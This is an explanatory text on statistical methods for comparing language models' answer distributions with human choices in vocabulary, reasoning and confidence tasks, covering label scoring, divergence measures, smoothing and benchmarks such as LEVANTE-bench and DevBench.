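In a vocabulary trial with four pictures, people's choices give one distribution, but a single model can give several, depending on how the researcher reads its output. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, measured how much the method matters. They used multiple-choice questions that people had already answered, covering irony, metaphor and five other kinds of indirect meaning. They chose each model's answer in five ways: from text it wrote freely, the probability of each option's wording, the probability of each option's label, ratings on a five-point scale, and the similarity between its internal representations of question and option.

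The best method depended on the model. Scoring the labels worked best for three of the four models, while free writing worked slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For text-davinci-002, the most accurate method also varied by kind of question, with three different methods each doing best on some kinds. All four models are old, and the comparison with people used only how often they chose the intended meaning, not which wrong answers they preferred. The results still show that a researcher who tries several methods and reports one can make a model look more or less humanlike.

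### Reading a distribution from the model

Label scoring shows the model all the options at once, each with a letter, and applies a softmax to the letters' logits. This resembles a forced-choice task for people, but a model may favour a letter whichever option it labels. Suppose there are two options, and a model favours the right one by 1 in log odds and the letter A by 10. The log odds of the right option are 11 when it is A and −9 when it is B. Averaging these gives log odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, and removes the letter preference exactly. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives about 50%, which hides the model's preference for the right option.

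Changing the order of the options doesn't remove a model's preference for an option's content. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models favored popular wrong answers, whether this was measured from answer letters or from the likelihood of complete answers.

Another method is to ask the model about each picture separately, for example "Does this picture show a hoe?", and subtract the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". If the answers are calibrated and independent and exactly one picture is correct, a softmax over these differences gives the right probabilities. This is because the chance that picture k matches and all the others don't is proportional to pₖ/(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the probability of "Yes", and the difference between the two logits is the logarithm of that ratio. With "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the result is 0.85,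 0.14 and 0.01. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum gives a much flatter 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Unlike this division, the softmax also cancels any bias toward "Yes" that adds the same amount to every difference.

When the options are sentences, a researcher can score each one by its probability after the question. This favours short and common wordings. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried averaging over the words, which corrects for length, and dividing by the sentence's probability without the context, which corrects for how common it is. The second correction can reverse an answer. If "It is raining" is 20 times as likely as "It is drizzling" without the context but 4 times as likely with it, the corrected scores favour drizzle by 5 to 1.

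To find out whether a model expects a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" directly after those words. Quoting the words and asking the model which verb is likely to come next adds a further step. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt, using six models and tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The direct method nearly always did at least as well as prompting. They also found that the item-by-item correlation between prompted and direct preferences weakened as the prompt or the task moved further from plain word prediction.

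A wrong answer to a prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The largest model in the test was GPT-3.5, and newer models follow instructions much better, so the gap between prompted answers and direct probabilities may now be smaller. The choice between the two methods also depends on the task people were given. Direct probabilities suit reading times, because readers aren't asked about the next word. If people chose from a list, a prompt with the same list is closer to their task.

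### Repeated answers in LEVANTE-bench

The remaining method is to sample many answers from the model and count how often each one occurs. It works for commercial models that don't expose logits, and it captures variation from reasoning before an answer. The sampling temperature then plays the role of β, but researchers usually don't fit it to human data.

Tan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DevBench, released LEVANTE-bench in June 2026. It uses this method to compare models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, maths, matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of images), mental rotation, and theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings). In the main tests, which were in English, each model answered every item at least 10 times, with the options in a new order each time.

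The children took adaptive tests, so more able children saw harder items. Tan and colleagues therefore grouped the children by estimated ability and computed the KL divergence from each group's answers to the model's. They left out items with fewer than 10 answers from a group. With exactly 10 answers and four options, chance variation in the share of children choosing each option is enough to add roughly 0.15 nats to the divergence.

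In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to more able children, and the smallest models were closer to less able ones. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the divergence depended more on the model and usually changed little with the children's ability. In mental rotation, where every model performed close to chance, the divergence was low and nearly constant.

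### The cost of an answer the model never gave

KL divergence is infinite if people choose an option to which the model gives a probability of zero. Ten answers often leave some option without a single choice, so Tan and colleagues added 10⁻¹² to every proportion. This keeps the result finite but still makes it very large. If 20% of children choose an option that the model never produced, that option alone contributes

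0.2 × ln(0.2 / 10⁻¹²) = 5.2 nats.

A uniform prediction over four options has a divergence of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so one missing answer outweighs everything else about the item. An answer can also be missing by chance. A model with a 20% probability of choosing an option will miss it in all 10 runs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107.

Add-one smoothing is a milder correction that adds one imaginary answer to each option. An option with no answers in 10 runs then gets a probability of 1/14, and the same term is 0.21 nats. The table shows the average divergence for an item on which children split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%:

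| Model | Exact probabilities | 10 runs, adding 10⁻¹² | 10 runs, add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly the children's probabilities | 0 | 2.31 | 0.08 |
| Guesses at random | 0.30 | 1.84 | 0.39 |

With the tiny constant, the random guesser scores better than the perfect model because it is less likely to leave out an option that children chose. Add-one smoothing ranks the two correctly, but it pulls the results towards a uniform distribution. If a model gives the same answer in all 10 runs, that answer gets a probability of only 79%. Using more runs is the better remedy, because an option with a probability of 10% never appears in 35% of sets of 10 runs but in only 0.5% of sets of 50.

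The constant could explain much of the pattern in LEVANTE-bench. If 95% of children are right and the rest all choose the same wrong answer, a model that is always right has a divergence of 1.2 nats. If only 60% of children are right, its divergence is 10.4 nats. An accurate model will therefore look closer to more able children, whatever mistakes the children make. A weak model that spreads its answers avoids the largest penalties, so it can look closer to less able children without sharing their errors. Mental rotation has only two options, and a model that guesses will produce both in 10 runs on 99.8% of items, which is consistent with the low and constant divergence on that task.

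Changing the order of the options adds to the problem because a model that always answers A then looks like a random guesser, and counting answers can't recover the log odds that would reveal the difference. These explanations are inferences from the formula. Recomputing the scores with add-one smoothing and more runs would test them, and the smoothing needs only the answers already collected.

### What each measure ignores

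Even with exact probabilities, different measures can disagree about which model is closer to people. In the next table, people split 70%, 20% and 10% across three options. Model A assigns them 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, which nearly rules out the least popular answer. Model B assigns 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which is too even.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from people to model | 0.37 | 0.14 |
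| KL divergence from model to people | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 |

The KL divergence from people to model strongly penalises a model for missing answers that people give. The reverse divergence mainly penalises answers that the model gives and people don't, so it penalises model A only lightly. Only the first direction corresponds to the likelihood of the human choices.

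*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses KL divergence together with the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The language model PaLM-540b assigned a probability of 0.5% to "always justifiable" when asked about abortion, while 12% of French respondents chose that answer. This option contributes 0.38 nats to the KL divergence but only 0.06 to the total variation distance. Reporting both measures helps a reader see whether a model is moderately wrong about many answers or assigns almost no probability to an answer that a minority gives.

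Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and then averages the results. It stays finite when a probability is zero. The answer that 20% of children gave and the model never produced would add 0.07 nats instead of 5.2. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so it behaves like an ordinary distance. However, a difference in score no longer measures how much more probable the human data are under one model than under another.

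Rank correlation depends only on the order of the options, so both models in the table get a perfect score. It can also show no agreement between models and people even when a measure of overall uncertainty shows some. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten language models 2,998 survey questions. For every model, the entropy over the answer letters correlated above 0.5 with the entropy of people's answers, but the models' ranking of the options was no closer to the human ranking than a random order.

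Questions with more options tend to have higher entropy for both people and models, which could produce part of the correlation. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would settle this. Each model was also given each question with its options in only one order, so a bias toward certain letters could have distorted the rankings. Averaging log odds over several orders would settle that.

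Correlating a model's accuracy on each item with how easy people find the item ignores which wrong answers the model and people choose. In LEVANTE-bench, these correlations were mostly positive but small. For example, models were relatively weak at addition, whereas people were relatively weak at fractions. The measure also fails for very accurate models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every retained maths item right, so their accuracy didn't vary and no correlation could be calculated.

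Representational similarity analysis doesn't require the model to choose an answer. It measures how similar the model's internal representations are for each pair of items and correlates these similarities with human ones, so it doesn't test whether the model can match a picture to the right word. On DevBench's test of how infants group objects, Tan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.246 for a network with random weights, almost the same as the 0.251 between two halves of the infant sample. The best trained model reached 0.138. An untrained network can therefore score high on this test, though the data came from only 73 infants.

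When measures are combined, such a result can determine the ranking. Lin and colleagues' overall score includes two of these correlations and divergences converted to 1/(1 + D*). With this conversion, the same reduction in divergence counts for more when the divergence is already small. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 raises the converted value by 0.091, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it by 0.029.

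The average was also slightly higher for a CLIP-style model trained with a quarter of its captions shuffled (0.568) than for one trained with correct captions (0.565). The model with shuffled captions was worse on three of the four divergences, equal on the fourth, and worse on one of the correlations. Its average was higher only because of the infant grouping task, on which the untrained network had outscored all the trained ones. The difference between the averages is smaller than the variation between training runs, but separate scores would have shown clearly which model was closer to human choices.

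### Checks on the fitted link

Fitting β on some items and scoring the model on others tests whether one scale suits both. A random split adds little when the link has only one fitted parameter. Fitting β on easy items and testing it on hard ones reveals more. In the earlier example with two age groups, the β fitted to adults' 90/10 responses did far worse than a uniform prediction on three-year-olds' 60/40 responses. A fitted β can't do worse than a uniform prediction on the items used to fit it.

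Researchers should also compare a score with the uniform limit and with a human baseline. To get the baseline in DevBench, Tan and colleagues split the participants into random halves 1,000 times, computed the fitted divergence between the halves each time, and took the median. On the vocabulary task, the human baseline was 0.091, the best model scored 0.179, and the untrained network scored 0.740. On the TROG grammar task, the baseline was 0.028, the best model scored 0.576, and the untrained network scored 0.908. The best model's score was therefore 86% of the way from the untrained network's score to the human baseline on vocabulary, but only 38% of the way on grammar.

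The human baseline is more lenient than it looks. It compares two halves of the sample, each with twice the sampling variance of the whole, so chance contributes about four times as much to the baseline as to the score of a model compared with everyone. A model with exactly the right probabilities for the population would score about 0.02 on the vocabulary task, compared with the baseline of 0.091. This also explains how two models could score 0.008 and 0.009 on looking-while-listening, slightly below the human baseline of 0.010, without matching children better than other children do.

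If some people guess, the choice rule can include a lapse rate λ:

probability of option k = λ/K + (1 − λ) softmax(βz)ₖ

In the earlier example with 30% of children guessing, no single value of β could match the 77.5% share for words with logit gaps of both 4 and 8. With a lapse rate of λ = 0.3 and β = 2, the rule predicts 77.4% and 77.5%. The lapse rate also keeps every predicted probability above zero, which limits how much a single surprising answer can worsen the fit.

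Researchers can't always separate the guessing rate λ from the score multiplier β. If the model's scores for the two options differ by 2 on every item, an 80/20 split in children's answers fits both λ = 0 with β = 0.69 and λ = 0.4 with a very large β. Items with a range of score gaps help, and so do control items that every child should know. If children choose the right picture 77.5% of the time on four-picture control items, λ is about 0.3, and the researcher can fix it at that value before fitting β to the other items. Doing this for each age group would show whether younger children's answers are more evenly spread because they guess more often or because their preferences are weaker.

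A plot can show how the link fails. Each point represents a pair of options, with the logarithm of the ratio of their human shares on the vertical axis and the difference between their logits on the horizontal axis. If the softmax link holds, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope β, apart from sampling error. Guessing flattens the line at both ends. With 30% of people guessing among four pictures, the human log odds can't exceed ln(0.775/0.075), about 2.3, however large the logit gap. Separate lines for nouns and verbs would mean that they need different values of β, and wide scatter around one line would mean that the model's logits are wrong for individual items. Adding half a response to each count keeps the logarithms finite when nobody chose an option.

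The last check is to repeat the comparison with another reasonable link and see whether the models keep their order. Before the main LEVANTE-bench tests, Tan and colleagues varied the prompts for several models. Qwen 0.8B's accuracy on vocabulary ranged from 48% to 84%. On matrix reasoning, an instruction to act as an expert raised InternVL 8B's accuracy from 44% to 57% but lowered InternVL 2B's from 38% to 18%. The larger model was ahead with and without the instruction, but its lead grew from 6 percentage points to 39. Tan and colleagues chose a minimal prompt because its worst results across models were competitive, which is a fair rule for a benchmark. A claim that one model is more humanlike than another should also hold under a second prompt, and preferably for both logits and repeated answers when both are available.

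### Models built to predict human confidence

All these checks test whether the model's probabilities fit human behaviour. Some researchers instead ask people how confident they are and test which quantity in a network predicts the confidence they report. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, showed 60 people noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8. Each person named the digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers compared these ratings with quantities in RTNet, an image network whose weights vary randomly from step to step. RTNet processes the same image repeatedly and adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold.

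Shekhar and colleagues tested seven rules for turning RTNet's evidence into confidence. For each rule and person, they fitted three cut-offs that divide the rule's output into four ratings. The best rule was the difference in evidence between the top two digits. The worst was the posterior probability of the chosen digit, which corresponds to confidence in machine learning. Its AIC, a measure of fit that is lower for better models, was on average 81 points per person higher than the best rule's, and a softmax rule's was 70 points higher.

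Because the cut-offs are fitted, a rule has to put the trials in the right order but doesn't have to be calibrated. A simple error of scale in the final confidence therefore can't explain the poor results for probabilities. Temperature could still matter because, with eight options, it can change the order of the trials. Lowering the softmax temperature brings that order closer to the one given by the gap between the top two logits, so a softmax rule with a fitted temperature might do better. The winning rule, like all the others, failed to match people's confidence in one respect. It predicted more confidence when people were told to be accurate than when they were told to be fast, but these participants showed no significant difference. The study is a good reason to test the gap between the top two logits alongside the softmax probability when comparing model outputs with people's ratings.

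Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, changed the network's output instead. Their model receives a sound through two simulated ears and outputs a distribution over directions, made of five bell-shaped components whose positions and widths depend on the sound. Training maximised the likelihood of the true locations and used no human confidence judgments. People heard sounds from an array of loudspeakers, judged where each came from, and bet between 1 and 5 cents on being right.

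The model's confidence correlated with people's bets at 0.90 across conditions in three experiments. A network with the same architecture and training data, but with a softmax over 504 locations, reached 0.81. In one of the experiments, Govindarajan and colleagues first used their model to pick ten natural sounds that should be hard to locate and ten that should be easy, and people bet less on the hard ones. A shorter paper from the same group, *Confidence in Sound Localization Reflects Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation* (Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott, 2025), reports that people and the model also made larger errors on the same sounds, with a correlation of about 0.8 after correcting for noise.

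Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the softmax network's weaker match to cross-entropy, which they say encourages overconfidence. That can't be the whole explanation, since cross-entropy is also a negative log-likelihood and is lowest at the true probabilities. A more likely cause is that a softmax treats the 504 locations as unrelated. In two of the three experiments, the researchers also used different confidence measures for the two networks, the width of the distribution for their own model and entropy for the softmax network. Entropy is the same whether a network splits its probability evenly between two neighbouring directions or between front and back, but a person would be far less sure in the second case. Computing the same width from the softmax network's 504 probabilities would show how much of the difference comes from training.

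The correlations also don't test the absolute level of confidence, because the researchers mapped the model's values onto the five bets by rank. A model could therefore be far too confident about every sound and still reach a correlation of 0.90. To test calibration as well, one could take the probability the model assigns to a sound being within, say, 10 degrees of its estimate, compare it with how often sounds fall within that range, and then ask people for the same probability.
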